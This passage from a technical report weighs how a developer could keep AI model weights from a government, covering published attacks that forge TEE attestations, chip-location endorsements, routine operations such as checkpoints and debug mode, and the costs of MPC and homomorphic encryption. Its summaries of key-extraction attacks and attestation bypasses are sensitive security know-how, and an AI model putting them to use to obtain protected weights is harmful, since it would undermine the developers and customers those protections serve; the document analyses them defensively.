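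The vendors would have strong reasons to fight a state's demand to forge attestations. A single exposed forgery would give every customer cause to doubt every chip the company had certified. AMD has a great deal to lose because its design, as Asad and colleagues describe it, trades "trust in many parties for concentrated trust in one".

### Forging attestations without the vendor

A government that can't compel a vendor may be able to take a key from a chip. Researchers published three cheap physical attacks in the autumn of 2025 and a software attack in May 2026.

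| Attack | What the researchers obtained | Hardware | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| WireTap | Intel attestation key | Intel servers with DDR4 memory | Up to about $1,000 |
| Battering RAM | Protected data | Intel and AMD servers with DDR4 memory | Under €50 |
| TEE.fail | Intel attestation key, and signing keys from an AMD confidential virtual machine | Intel and AMD servers with DDR5 memory | Under $1,000 |
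| Milan root seed | The secret behind all of a chip's attestation keys | AMD EPYC Milan | No special equipment |

Teams at Georgia Tech and Purdue carried out the WireTap attack, and teams at KU Leuven and Birmingham carried out the Battering RAM attack. Keysight's *Security Highlight* (2025) puts the cost of their devices at $50 to $1,000, while KU Leuven says its own cost less than 50 euros. Intel and AMD replied that they don't promise their products will stop physical attacks. SecurityWeek reported that software and firmware updates can't fix Battering RAM, although Intel said a memory-encryption feature in some of its processors could provide additional protection.

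In *TEE.fail*, Chuang, Seto and colleagues extended this kind of attack to the newer DDR5 memory. They extracted an attestation key from an Intel machine that Intel's own checks rated as fully up to date, and could then sign any attestation they liked. Earlier work had put the cost of the equipment for such an attack at about $170,000, but they built theirs from second-hand parts for under $1,000.

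The researchers then used the key against working systems, including dstack, an open-source confidential computing system. They ran a language model application with no TEE protection while it passed NVIDIA's attestation, using evidence from a GPU in a different computer. They did this without breaking the GPU. The software accepted a false CPU attestation and a genuine GPU attestation from the other computer.

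They also attacked Secret, a blockchain network in which every validating machine holds the same master key. They obtained that key from a single machine without using a forged attestation. Better attestation alone would therefore not be enough, because someone who can read a TEE's memory can take the data key directly.

Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) lists its fourth- and fifth-generation Xeon processors and Xeon 6 as affected, and still treats such attacks as out of scope. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) says the company plans no mitigation. Chuang and colleagues report that Intel told them an update could not fix the memory encryption in existing CPUs.

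Intel could still revoke the stolen key. The researchers had built a bot that issued false attestations, and in November 2025 Intel updated its revocation lists so that verifiers would reject them. A verifier using an older stored list would still accept them. A developer worried about depending on Intel can check attestations from a local store without contacting Intel's live services, but then has to keep the store up to date. Revocation also works only for thefts Intel knows about, and a government that stole a key would be unlikely to reveal the theft.

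In the 2026 attack, Shen and Qin used software alone, without physical access, to extract the root seed from an AMD EPYC Milan processor, the first generation to support AMD's current form of confidential virtual machine. With the seed, an attacker can forge attestations for that chip claiming any firmware version. Anyone with full control of the host could do this, including a cloud company acting under an order.

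AMD's *MilanLaunchy Firmware Loader*, a security brief on the first step, calls it a legacy attack that the company mitigated in 2021. AMD told the researchers it didn't believe the extraction itself required any action, because the attack depended on that earlier flaw. This is not very reassuring to a customer deciding whether to trust a remote machine, because requiring recent firmware won't exclude a compromised Milan chip, since its attestation can be forged to show the newest version. The safer policy is to refuse Milan chips. Shen and Qin did not demonstrate the attack on later generations.

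### Why physical attacks are out of scope

Vendors designed confidential computing for customers who distrust a cloud company's software and staff but accept that its building is secure. AMD's design, like *C8s*, assumes that the host's software is untrusted but that whoever holds the hardware can be trusted. Asad and colleagues point out that one company usually controls both.

Performance is part of the reason. Intel's older TEEs for personal computers had stronger memory protection but covered only 512 megabytes. According to Chuang and colleagues, Intel weakened the protection to raise the limit to a terabyte. The weights of Kimi K3 are about 3,000 times larger than the old limit. Sakurai thinks it is unrealistic, as of 2026, to wait for hardware with both the larger capacity and the stronger protection.

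Rezabek, Kilbourn and colleagues (2025) argue in *Proof of Cloud* that a cloud company would lose far more in reputation and future business than it could gain by attacking its own servers. This is probably right for a company acting freely. But a company that receives a secret order risks a penalty if it refuses, and its customers may never learn that it complied.

TEE.fail, a 2025 attack, requires physical access to the server and control of the host's operating system. A government that can enter the data center could get both through the cloud company. Schneier on Security's *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* (2025) reports that the attack takes three minutes. Fitting the attack device would probably involve switching the server off, so the developer might see a restart, but servers restart for many ordinary reasons. After the restart, the server would present a genuine attestation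 and the KMS would send it the data key.

The government might not have to enter the developer's data center. A stolen Intel key can sign a false attestation anywhere, so government engineers could buy a server of the right type and steal its key in their own laboratory, where the data center's guards couldn't see them.

### Evidence of where a machine is

Ordinary attestation identifies the chip and the software but not the building. Several proposals fill this gap by having someone vouch for the machine's location or owner. The simplest is a list of approved processors. Every server CPU has a unique chip ID, so a KMS can refuse any chip that isn't on the list. Chuang and colleagues report that after their disclosure, several blockchain projects were adopting such lists or location checks.

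With Sakurai's TEE Anchor, an organization replaces the list with certificates, signing one for the chip ID of each machine it manages. The KMS checks the attestation as usual, then checks that the chip ID in it matches one of the organization's certificates. A key stolen from another server fails this test, because the vendor's certificate ties the key to the chip it came from. The extra check took about 5 milliseconds in Sakurai's tests. The scheme covers Intel, AMD and Arm designs, and an organization can revoke its own certificates without waiting for the vendor. Intel has a similar proposal, Platform Ownership Endorsements, for its own processors.

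Proof of Cloud goes further by collecting a second live signature. Many servers contain a Trusted Platform Module (TPM), a security chip that records which software the host started. The cloud company certifies the TPM, and the KMS checks that the TPM's records and the TEE's attestation describe the same machine. Rezabek and colleagues built a prototype on Intel servers at Google Cloud. They found that AMD's current attestation lacks measurements the method needs. Sakurai objects that TPMs have had their own security flaws and are slow, citing about 300 milliseconds for a virtual TPM's signature and 550 for a physical one. That delay hardly matters when a server is about to load a terabyte of weights.

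A separate group with a similar name, the Proof of Cloud Alliance, keeps a shared registry that links chip IDs to physical locations. Its methods include having members witness a machine in person and attaching radio tags that reveal tampering. Adding a machine requires a majority vote of the members.

These schemes would have different effects on a government, depending on its approach. The table gives the likely results.

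| What the government does | Attestation alone | TEE Anchor | Proof of Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steals a key from a server it bought | Gets the data key | Fails, because nobody endorsed that chip | Fails, because the server has no certified TPM |
| Orders the CPU vendor to certify a false device | Gets the data key | Succeeds if the vendor copies an endorsed chip ID | Also needs the cloud company's help |
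| Attacks an endorsed server in its data center | Gets the data key | Gets the data key | Gets the data key |

TEE Anchor is cheaper and easier to adopt, and it would stop most thieves. Proof of Cloud should do better against a compelled chip vendor, because the vendor can't produce the TPM's signature. A public log of every certificate that vendors issue would help TEE Anchor against a compelled vendor, since people could notice two certificates for the same chip ID and firmware version. The vendors would have to agree to the log, and someone would have to check that they recorded every certificate.

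None of the schemes helps when officials have physical access to the server. The certificate correctly shows that the server belongs to a reputable cloud company, but it doesn't show who has opened the case. Sakurai explicitly excludes attackers with physical access to the organization's own machines.

The endorsements therefore add another party that must be trusted. If a developer rents its servers, a government can order the cloud company to endorse a machine in a government laboratory. If the developer owns its data center, it signs the endorsements itself, and the government can give it the same order. The Alliance's vote is harder to compel if its members are in several countries, but it only protects the registry, and a government with access to a listed data center doesn't need to add a machine.

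### Would several vendors be safer than one?

With confidential GPUs, the KMS can already require attestations from two vendors, one for the CPU and one for the GPU. TEE.fail got around this with a stolen key for only one of the two, by borrowing the other attestation. To get the benefit of both, the KMS would need proof that the CPU and the GPU were in the same machine. That proof would have to come from the GPU, or from something else the forger didn't control, because a false CPU attestation could not provide it.

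The rule for combining vendors matters as well. Suppose a government has a 10% chance of compelling or breaking each of two vendors, independently. If the KMS accepts an attestation from either vendor, the chance that the government can forge what it needs is

1 − (0.9)² = 19%

If the KMS requires both and checks that they belong together, the chance is 1%. A developer that rents Intel servers from one cloud company and AMD servers from another has probably set up the first rule without meaning to.

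As with custodians, the 1% figure assumes that the vendors are independent, so a second American vendor would add little protection against the US government. A vendor abroad would help more. The market may be moving toward a single vendor, since NVIDIA's Vera Rubin racks pair its GPUs with its own CPUs. If NVIDIA certifies both, one government order to NVIDIA could cover the whole rack.

A developer could also split the data key, releasing one share only to an Intel TEE and the other only to an AMD TEE. But something has to combine the shares before it can decrypt the weights. If the Intel TEE does this, it receives its own share from the KMS, then shows its attestation to the AMD TEE, which sends the second share. A government with a forged Intel attestation could collect both shares the same way, without attacking AMD.

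## Which routine operations give people access to the weights?

Even if every attestation is genuine, a developer's staff have to keep the model working. They restart it after failures, debug it, move it to new hardware and retire old software. Each of these jobs requires someone with access to the weights or the power to grant it, and a court can order the developer to use that access.

### Restarting after a failure

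Training runs on thousands of chips break down often. Meta trained Llama 3, a model with 405 billion weights, on 16,384 H100 GPUs. *MoFa* (2025) recounts that the run had 419 unexpected failures in 54 days, or about one every three hours. *SPARe* (2026) cites measurements showing that the average time between failures is inversely proportional to the number of GPUs. At Llama 3's failure rate per GPU, the 512 accelerators planned for A.X K2 would have about 17 failures in 70 days, and a run on 100,000 GPUs would have about one every half hour.

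Meta's newer figure is worse, at one failure every 18 minutes (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, 2026).

Developers save checkpoints so that they can resume training after an interruption. Besides the weights, a checkpoint contains the optimizer's state, which is used to calculate the next adjustment, and a record of how far the run has got through its data. Meta's GPUs write a checkpoint to remote storage every 100 steps, and a step takes about 20 seconds. At that pace, a 70-day run would produce about 3,000 checkpoints. The developer could delete most of them soon afterwards, but its storage staff would always have access to a nearly current copy of the model.

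Meta and ByteDance made training more reliable by keeping more copies of the weights in more places. At Meta, restarting the whole cluster takes up to 10 minutes, which would leave only 8 of every 18 minutes for training. Meta therefore divides the GPUs into 10 to 20 groups, each with a full copy of the model, so that the others can continue when one fails. To rejoin, a repaired group copies the latest weights from a healthy one, whose GPUs write them to ordinary CPU memory and send them over HTTP. Dividing the GPUs this way raised the share of time spent training from 44% to 80%. *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that can save a checkpoint at every step and spreads the backups over machines unlikely to fail together.

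A developer could encrypt these copies so that only TEEs running the approved training software can decrypt them. But with one failure every 18 minutes, machines would request the key about 80 times a day. Custodians could not review each request, so they would have to approve a standing rule that covers replacement machines. This rule need not expose the weights, because a replacement runs the same software as the machine it replaces.

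The rule doesn't cover unencrypted backups, which Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn can defeat the protection.

### Finding bugs

Engineers can diagnose many failures without seeing any weights. Meta's diagnostic tool finds the server holding up a run by examining records of how the GPUs communicate. When Salpekar and colleagues deliberately caused about 1,500 failures, the tool identified the right server 97.8% of the time.

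Silent data corruption, in which a faulty chip produces wrong numbers without reporting an error, is harder to trace. Numerical errors interrupted a Meta run on about 32,000 GPUs 37 times, and finding the causes took several hours to several days. Engineers traced one case to 32 neighboring weights, out of 2 trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped by more than 10 million. To find them, the engineers needed to examine individual weights.

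Engineers also change the software during training. Wan and colleagues counted 9,582 manual restarts for code or data changes across all of ByteDance's training jobs in three months, or about a hundred a day. Under attestation-gated key release, someone would have to approve each new version of the code.

It would be quicker to turn on debug mode, which brings back the tools for pausing a program and inspecting its memory that a TEE normally disables. On AMD chips, as Asad and colleagues explain, the attestation reports debug mode in a different field from the measurement. An approved image can therefore show its usual measurement while running in debug mode, and the KMS has to check both:

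release the data key if H(image) ∈ A and debug mode is off

Anyone who can remove the second condition can read the weights without writing an export function.

Interpretability researchers, who study how a model arrives at its answers, want to read both its weights and its activations. Activations are the intermediate numbers that pass between layers, such as the output y = (7, 3) in the first section. Showing researchers only the activations would not protect the weights, because researchers can work out the weights from them. With the same W, the input (1, 0) produces (2, 0), which is the first column of W, and the input (0, 1) produces (−1, 3), which is the second. Any two inputs are enough to recover W, as long as neither is a multiple of the other.

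To calculate the weights of a layer with 10,000 inputs, a researcher would need about 10,000 sets of activations, and the model produces one for each word or word fragment it reads. Rounding errors would complicate the calculation, but a developer should still assume that anyone with unrestricted access to activations can get the weights.

A safer approach is to run the diagnostic tools inside the TEE and output only a short result, such as the name of a faulty server. Meta already has a tool that repeats the same training steps on different servers and checks for mismatched results, which staff can use to find the faulty server without seeing any weights. Research is harder to confine because researchers often don't know in advance what they will want to look at.

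### Moving to new hardware

A developer that changes chips or cloud companies often has to convert its weights, because the new system may spread them over a different number of chips or store them in a different numerical format. The conversion program reads every weight and writes out a complete copy. If the program runs on an ordinary server, whoever operates that server can keep the copy.

The developer could instead run the converter in a TEE. The converter would decrypt the old files, rearrange the weights and encrypt them with a new key, which the KMS would release only to approved TEEs on the new hardware. Staff would never handle plaintext, but someone would still have to choose the destination and could be ordered to approve a government machine. If the new chips have no TEE, the weights lose this protection when they arrive.

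Cloud companies also move virtual machines between servers while they run, which is called live migration. Intel lists it as a new feature in version 1.5 of TDX, its technology for confidential virtual machines. Google examined it with Intel in 2025 for the *Security Assessment of Intel TDX with support for Live Migration* (Swidowski, Moghimi and colleagues, 2026). SecurityWeek reported that one flaw Google highlighted let a malicious host switch a virtual machine to debug mode and read everything in it. The host could do this by changing the machine's settings just after the TDX software had checked them, while the receiving server was importing the machine. Intel (2026) released firmware updates in February.

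The flaw affected virtual machines set up to allow migration. A developer can usually load its model again on another server, so it has little need for migration and can leave it off.

Security updates also require someone to change the key-release rules. After an update to an AMD chip's firmware, AMD may need time to publish the matching certificate, and the chip can keep signing with the old version's key until then. A KMS that required the new version immediately would reject machines that had already installed it. The measurement covers the virtual machine's startup firmware and operating system kernel, and even changing the number of processors assigned to the virtual machine can alter it. A developer therefore needs people who can edit the rules quickly, sometimes during a security emergency.

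The developer could avoid some of this work by approving a signing key instead of individual images. AMD's attestation can show which key authorized a virtual machine, and the KMS could accept anything signed with that key. But then an order would only have to reach whoever controls the signing key, because they could sign the export image without anyone editing the approved list.

### Retired software

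When a developer replaces an image, the old one can still get the data key until someone removes it from the approved list. At two updates a week, a developer that never removed any would have about 200 approved images after two years. Suppose each had a 1% chance of containing a flaw that exposes the weights. If the flaws were independent, the chance of at least one would be

1 − (0.99)²⁰⁰ ≈ 87%

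Real versions share most of their code, so their flaws wouldn't be independent. But the shared code also means a published fix for the newest version can show an attacker what is wrong with all the earlier ones.

Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attack on retired images. It would be especially useful to a government if independent custodians had to approve each new image, because they have already approved the retired one and would not need to vote again. The government could order the developer to start the retired image and explain how to exploit it.

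However, engineers have a good reason to keep old versions. ByteDance's system, for example, can return to earlier code when a new version seems to be causing failures. A reasonable compromise is to keep the last two or three versions and remove the rest. AMD lets the owner of a virtual machine include a security version number in the signed information that authorizes the machine. A KMS could require a minimum number, and raising that minimum would retire every older image at once.

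AMD's chips also reject versions of their own firmware below a set minimum. A hostile host can still choose an older version above that minimum, so the KMS needs to set its own minimum.

### Emergency access

Someone might delete the wrong measurement from the approved list, or a bug in the KMS might lock out every server. To prepare for that, a developer could keep an emergency credential, such as a smart card in a safe, that overrides the normal rules. The credential has to work when the usual checks fail, so the developer could also use it to comply with a court order for the weights.

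Apple had a set of cards like this and destroyed them. In *Behind the Scenes with iOS Security*, Krstić (2016) explained how the company protects backups of iCloud Keychain, which stores users' passwords. An iPhone encrypts the backup with a random key that only a group of five hardware security modules can unlock. To recover the backup, a user who has lost every device must prove they know a security code, usually the old device's passcode. A majority of the modules must authorize each attempt, and they block further attempts after 10 failures.

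Apple could have bypassed the limit by loading new software onto the modules, but doing so required a set of administration cards. Three departments kept the cards in different safes. Before the modules went into service, representatives of all three met, checked that the cards were the originals, and ran them through a blender. They also attested that they had not used the cards to sign any other software that the modules would accept, and that they knew of no other way to change the modules' software.

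Sharing the cards among departments protected Apple from a dishonest employee, but a single order to Apple would have covered all three departments. Destroying the cards protected existing backups from Apple too. It did not protect future backups because, as MacSurfer reports, Apple can still build a new set of modules and send out an iPhone update that connects to them. *Apple's Cloud Key Vault* (2016) says that Apple would have to replace the modules to give police access through the system. An order to do that would be compelled alteration, and it would reach users' data only if their phones connected to the new modules.

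### How Signal updates a system it can't read

Signal had a similar problem with contact lists and other account data. Its *Technology Preview for secure value recovery* explains that a key stored only on a phone can be lost with the phone, and that a password people can remember is often easy to guess.

*Secret Key Recovery in a Global-Scale End-to-End Encryption System* (Connell, Fang et al., 2024) describes a design that lets users recover a key with a PIN. The design splits the secret among three groups of TEEs: Intel's hosted by Microsoft, AMD's hosted by Google, and Amazon's own. An attacker has to break all three to get around the limit on PIN guesses. Signal had released part of the system to millions of users by the time the paper appeared.

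The TEEs keep the secrets only in memory, with copies on several machines in case one fails. When Signal updates the software, the new version can't get any data from the old one. The user's phone checks the new version and stores its secret there only if it passes, so Signal can't approve an update that reads the secrets already stored. This protection depends on Signal's phone app, which is open source so that outsiders can inspect it.

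Signal chose security over availability. A user who loses their phone and forgets their PIN can't recover the key, so the app occasionally asks for the PIN to help users remember it. If an entire group of TEEs failed, most users would lose nothing, because their phones would still have the secret and could back it up again. Only people who lost their phones before the replacement group was ready would be affected.

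### Could a developer do the same with a model?

Losing a model would do far more damage than losing one user's backup. At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a 70-day run on 100,000 GPUs costs $336 million. The developer would also need at least another 70 days to train a replacement, and might lose customers in the meantime.

Hardware failure alone doesn't make recovery keys necessary. A popular model might run in thousands of TEEs in several data centers, and each could pass the data key to a new TEE running the same image. The developer would lose the model only if all of them failed at once. A bug in the shared software could cause that, but careful testing might keep the risk small. If it were 1% a year, the expected cost of retraining would be about $3.4 million a year, which a large developer could afford.

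Software updates are the bigger obstacle. Apple and Signal can abandon an old system because users' phones still have the original data and can send it to a new one. A developer that had locked itself out of its weights would have no such copy. If the old software could transfer the weights to an approved successor, whoever approves the successor could approve software that exports the weights. Without such transfers, the developer couldn't fix bugs or move the model to new chips.

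A developer might accept that for a model it planned to replace within a year, but it would be a poor choice for a model the developer wanted to keep improving, since further training also needs access to the weights.

### Keeping recovery but limiting it

Most developers will want to keep some way to recover and update their models. The table shows how the main restrictions would affect an order addressed to the developer.

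| Restriction | What it does well | Effect on an order |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by several employees | Stops one dishonest employee | Little, since the company can instruct them all |
| Approval by outsiders in other countries | Stops the developer acting alone | Can resist it, unless enough of them are compelled too |
| Delay before a new image or destination can get the key | Gives staff time to stop a theft | Slows it |
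| Public log of every key release | Exposes secret use | Reveals it, perhaps too late |
| Repair and conversion tools that run only in a TEE | Keep weights away from staff during routine work | Resist it only if the developer can't approve other tools or destinations |
| No recovery key and no way to update | Removes the access altogether | Resists it, at the risk of losing the model |

A run that fails every 18 minutes can't wait a day for each restart, so the KMS should release the key immediately to replacement machines that run an approved image at an approved site. It should delay the release only when someone adds an image, a site or a conversion tool.

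A log works best if the KMS can't release a key without logging it, so the developer could program the KMS to wait until an outside organization has confirmed that the entry is public. A government would then also have to order a change to the KMS's software, and if the custodians controlled that software, they would see the request. Each entry should identify the chip, the image and the site, because one extra restart would be easy to miss among 80 routine ones a day.

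## Can weights be split among parties so that none ever holds them?

With release rules, custodians and TEEs, one group of chips still holds the complete weights in plaintext. Multiparty computation (MPC) methods avoid this by letting several parties compute a result together without revealing their private inputs to each other. Two or three companies could each store a share of the weights that looks like random numbers and run the model jointly without putting the shares together. Researchers have done this with a model of 7 billion weights, but even the fastest related systems are more than a thousand times slower than ordinary serving.

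### Multiplying with half a weight

Suppose a program uses additive secret sharing to split the weight 37 between two companies, working modulo 1009. It picks a random number, 600, for the first company and gives the second 446, because 600 + 446 = 1046 ≡ 37. Unlike Shamir sharing, which is often used for keys, additive sharing always requires every share to recover the secret. The first company learns nothing from its 600, because every weight from 0 to 1008 is still possible.

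Now both companies receive the input 5. Each multiplies its own share by it:

600 × 5 = 3000 ≡ 982 and 446 × 5 = 2230 ≡ 212

The results add up to 1194 ≡ 185, which is 37 × 5. A layer's matrix multiplication consists of many such products added together, so the companies can calculate all of y = Wx this way if both know x.

However, the companies can't reveal y to each other before moving on to the next layer, because anyone with enough activations can calculate the weights. Even if the user's prompt is public, they have to keep the first layer's output split between them, so every later layer multiplies a secret weight by a secret input.

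### When the input is secret too

If the companies hold shares w₁ and w₂ of the weight and x₁ and x₂ of the input, the product is

(w₁ + w₂)(x₁ + x₂) = w₁x₁ + w₁x₂ + w₂x₁ + w₂x₂

The first company can calculate w₁x₁ and the second can calculate w₂x₂. The two middle terms each need a number from both companies, so the companies have to communicate.

The usual solution is a Beaver triple, named after the cryptographer Donald Beaver. It consists of two random numbers, a and b, and their product c. The companies receive shares of all three in advance but don't know the numbers themselves. Say a = 20, b = 9 and c = 180. The companies use their shares to reveal two differences, d = w − a = 37 − 20 = 17 and e = x − b = 5 − 9 = −4. The product they want is then

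wx = c + db + ea + de = 180 + 153 − 80 − 68 = 185

Both companies know d and e, so each can calculate its share of the result from its shares of a, b and c. They learn nothing about the weight from the revealed 17, because neither knows a, and for any weight some value of a would give 17.

The program can't safely reuse a to hide a different number. If it also hid a weight of 40 with a = 20, the companies would see 17 and 20 and know that the weights differ by 3. A model therefore needs a huge supply of fresh random numbers.

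Many fast designs have a separate organization, the dealer, produce these numbers. The dealer knows a = 20 and each company knows d = 17, so the dealer and one company can add them to get 37. A government could then get the weights using the dealer's records and only one of the two companies. The companies can produce triples jointly without a dealer, but this takes more computing and communication.

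### Why the small steps cost so much

A language model applies several simple functions between its matrix multiplications. GELU turns strongly negative numbers into almost zero and leaves large positive ones nearly unchanged. Softmax converts a list of scores into proportions that add up to 1, and normalization keeps the numbers in a layer within a similar range. An ordinary chip computes these functions quickly, but they are difficult to compute in MPC because secret sharing directly supports only addition and multiplication.

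GELU, for example, depends on whether a number is positive or negative, and neither company can tell that from a random-looking share. *PUMA* (Dong, Lu and colleagues, 2023) divides GELU's inputs into four ranges. The output is 0 below −4 and equal to the input above 3, and two polynomials approximate the curve in between. The parties can't know which range applies, so they calculate the result for all four and multiply the right one by a secret 1 and the others by a secret 0. To get those zeros and ones, they have to compare secret numbers, which takes several exchanges of messages.

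Softmax requires the parties to find the largest score, approximate exponentials by repeated squaring and calculate a reciprocal. Normalization requires an inverse square root.

*FuseFSS* (Ma, Li and Schmid, 2026) speeds up these steps by doing much of the work before the input arrives. A dealer gives each of two servers a key that lets it calculate its share of a comparison by itself. On BERT-base, a language model from 2018 with about 110 million weights, the nonlinear steps still took 42% of the time, down from 56% with the best earlier system of this type.

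### How fast is it?

Dong and colleagues were the first to run a model as large as LLaMA-7B, which has 7 billion weights, under MPC. They used three servers without GPUs on a very fast network. The system became known for producing a token in about five minutes, though with an eight-token prompt it took 200 seconds and the servers exchanged 1.8 gigabytes. BumbleBee, a later system for two parties, needed about eight minutes per token on CPUs, according to *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026).

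GPUs have made MPC much faster since then. Ma and colleagues gave each of their two servers one Blackwell GPU. One pass took 5.6 seconds through LLaMA-7B with 16 tokens and 10.6 seconds through Llama-3.1-8B with 64 tokens. The Llama-3.1-8B pass also used up 160 gigabytes of key material, which took another 6.6 seconds to prepare. Each pass yields one new token, so a thousand-token answer would consume 160 terabytes at that rate.

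By comparison, Asad and Grunseid's B200 took 4.5 milliseconds per step with a 9-billion-weight model. On that measure, MPC is about 2,400 times slower than ordinary serving. The comparison is rough because the chips differ and an ordinary server doesn't reprocess earlier tokens at every step. But the slowdown is far larger than for any TEE. *SpliTEE* (2026) reports that even a TEE on a CPU without a GPU was on average only 14 times slower than an unprotected GPU.

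Ma and colleagues also treat the weights as public in their standard setting, because they aim to hide the user's prompt. Their method works with secret-shared weights too, but every matrix multiplication would then need triples. Dong and colleagues' much slower system kept the weights secret.

### The cost of distance

Companies in different countries are harder for one government to compel, but distance slows MPC badly. Ma and colleagues estimate the time for one pass as

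time = calculation + 2 × data ÷ bandwidth + rounds × delay

where a round is one exchange of messages and the delay is the time for a message to travel there and back. For BERT-base, the measured time of 1.1 seconds becomes 9.9 on a connection with a delay of 4 milliseconds. Their figures imply about 1,100 rounds per pass. Between Europe and the eastern United States, where the delay is roughly 80 milliseconds, the servers would spend about 90 seconds just waiting.

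BERT-base has 12 layers and Llama-3.1-8B has 32. With the same number of rounds per layer, Llama would need about 3,000 rounds for each token, or four minutes of waiting that faster chips would not shorten.

### At the size of a frontier model

Nobody appears to have run a frontier model this way. Dong and colleagues ran models with up to 7 billion weights, and Ma and colleagues up to 8 billion.

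A crude estimate assumes that the time grows in proportion to the number of weights. Kimi K3 uses 104 billion weights for each token, 13 times as many as Llama-3.1-8B has in total, so a token would take over two minutes on Ma and colleagues' hardware. But which weights it uses depends on the text. If the parties had to hide that choice by calculating with all 2.8 trillion, a token would take about an hour. These figures are probably somewhat too high because the nonlinear steps grow more slowly than the number of weights, but they also leave out the extra work of keeping the weights secret.

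More GPUs would shorten the wait but not reduce the total work. With each GPU working at a thousandth of its normal speed, a developer serving customers on 100,000 GPUs would need over 100 million to produce the same output. Confidential computing would require roughly 3,100 GPUs on top of the original 100,000.

Storage grows too, because a share has to look random and can't use the compact 4-bit format of the original weights. Dong and colleagues split each weight into three 64-bit pieces and gave each party two of them. With the same scheme, each party would store 45 terabytes for Kimi K3, compared with 1.6 terabytes for the ordinary files.

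### Computing on encrypted data with one server

Homomorphic encryption needs only one server and no independent partners. The server calculates directly on ciphertext, and whoever has the key decrypts the result. In a toy version, a phone holds the secret key 1009. To encrypt 3, it adds a random multiple of 10, say 20, and a random multiple of the key, say 5 × 1009 = 5045, to get 5068. The server, which doesn't have the key, multiplies that by a weight of 2 and returns 10,136. The phone divides by 1009, keeps the remainder, 46, and takes its last digit, 6, which is 3 × 2.

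The random 20 has meanwhile grown to 40. After enough calculations, this "noise" would exceed 1009 and make the answer wrong. Fully homomorphic schemes can refresh a ciphertext before that happens, in a step called bootstrapping that takes a lot of computation.

In these systems, the server normally has the weights in plaintext and only the user's prompt is encrypted. *Cerium* (Jayashankar, Kim and colleagues, 2025) and *Cachemir* (Yu, Soto and colleagues, 2026) both assume this. They would protect Alice's questions from an AI company, but the company could still hand over its model.

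*Efficient Decoding Methods for Language Models on Encrypted Data* (2025) also describes encrypting the weights instead. That could protect them from a cloud company, but someone has to decrypt the answers, and the same key would decrypt the weights. If the developer holds that key, a court can order the developer to use it. Custodians could share the key through threshold decryption, but they would then have to help decrypt every answer, and enough of them together could decrypt the weights.

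Encrypting the weights would also make the calculation slower. *General Linear-Layer Algorithms for Privacy-Preserving Transformer Inference* (2026) explains that multiplying two ciphertexts takes substantially more computation than multiplying a ciphertext by a plaintext number. Memory is a problem even with plaintext weights. Jayashankar and colleagues found that Llama-3-8B, whose ordinary files take up about 16 gigabytes, needs 112 terabytes once its weights are in the format the calculation requires. They cut this about a hundredfold by exploiting patterns in the way plaintext is encoded, but encrypted weights would not have these patterns.

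Even so, the speed is improving quickly. In 2025, a system called THOR took 602 seconds to run BERT-base on a single GPU. *TurboFHE* (You, Yang and colleagues, 2026) cut that to 24.6 seconds on one A100. It also processed a 128-token prompt with Llama-3-8B in 94.5 seconds on one H100, and in 21.6 seconds on eight newer GPUs. These times cover processing the prompt. Generating the answer takes longer, at up to 100 seconds per token in Yu and colleagues' tests.

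| Source | Method | Model | Hardware | Time | Who can read the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asad and Grunseid | Ordinary serving | Qwen3.5-9B | 1 B200 | 0.0045 seconds per token | Whoever runs the server |
| Dong and colleagues | MPC, three parties | LLaMA-7B | 3 CPU servers | 200 seconds per token | Any two parties together |
| Ma and colleagues | MPC, two parties and a dealer | Llama-3.1-8B | 1 GPU per party | 10.6 seconds per token | Everyone, in the standard setting |
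| Yu and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | GPU | Less than 100 seconds per token | The server |
| You and colleagues | Homomorphic encryption | Llama-3-8B | 8 RTX PRO 6000s | 21.6 seconds to read 128 tokens | The server |

Specialized chips may help. Intel has demonstrated Heracles, a homomorphic encryption processor that it says performs the basic operations 1,074 to 5,547 times faster than a 24-core server CPU, according to Tom's Hardware's *Intel's Heracles chip computes fully encrypted data without decrypting it*. That speedup doesn't apply to the language model results in the table, which already use GPUs. Jayashankar and colleagues estimate that their GPU system comes within a factor of 4.4 of the best specialized chip designs. Matching ordinary serving would require a speedup of about 20,000 times.

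### Could a developer train this way?

Splitting finished weights doesn't remove copies that already exist. In Dong and colleagues' design, the model's owner starts with the complete weights and sends shares to the computing parties. *Privacy-Preserving Inference for Quantized BERT Models* (2025) makes the owner one of the three parties. These designs suit an owner who wants to keep a model from customers and partners, but a government could order the owner to produce the original.

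The developer would have to destroy every other copy after splitting the weights, and proving it had done so would be as hard as it would be after moving them into a TEE. To avoid ever having a complete copy, the parties would have to start with shares of random weights and do all the training under MPC.

Researchers have trained small models under MPC for years. *LRD-MPC* (2026) names SecureML as one of the first systems to do so with deep learning. But training is harder than running a model, because the parties also have to calculate how each weight should change. *VeilTune* (2026) notes that this requires computing the derivative of every nonlinear function as well. Adam, a common training method, adds an inverse square root for every weight being trained. Training all the weights of A.X K2 with Adam would require 688 billion inverse square roots at each step.

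Approximation errors also matter more in training, because they carry over into every later update, whereas an error when running a model affects only one answer. The standard MPC approximation for inverse square roots works well for inputs between about 0.1 and 100, but nearly all the values Adam produces for this step are below 0.1. *VeilTune* offers better approximations, but it avoids most of the overhead by training only a small add-on to a public model.

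*Private LoRA Fine-tuning of Open-Source LLMs with Homomorphic Encryption* (2025) uses a similar add-on, and the server multiplies encrypted data by readable base weights. Neither system creates a large model that nobody can read. A.X K2's planned 70-day run would take about 190 years if MPC slowed it by a factor of a thousand.

### Giving each company some of the layers

Giving different layers to different companies is much faster. Suppose a model has 90 layers and three companies take 30 each. The first runs its layers and sends the activations to the second, which does the same and passes its results to the third. Each token would need only a few messages, so the total delay would be perhaps a tenth of a second even if the messages crossed the Atlantic.

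But each company would have its 30 layers in plaintext and could be ordered to hand them over. A government with two-thirds of a model might train replacements for the missing layers at a much lower cost than training a new model. The first and third companies could also help the government imitate the second's layers, because the first sees what goes into those layers and the third sees what comes out. With secret sharing, by contrast, all of one party's shares together reveal nothing about any layer.

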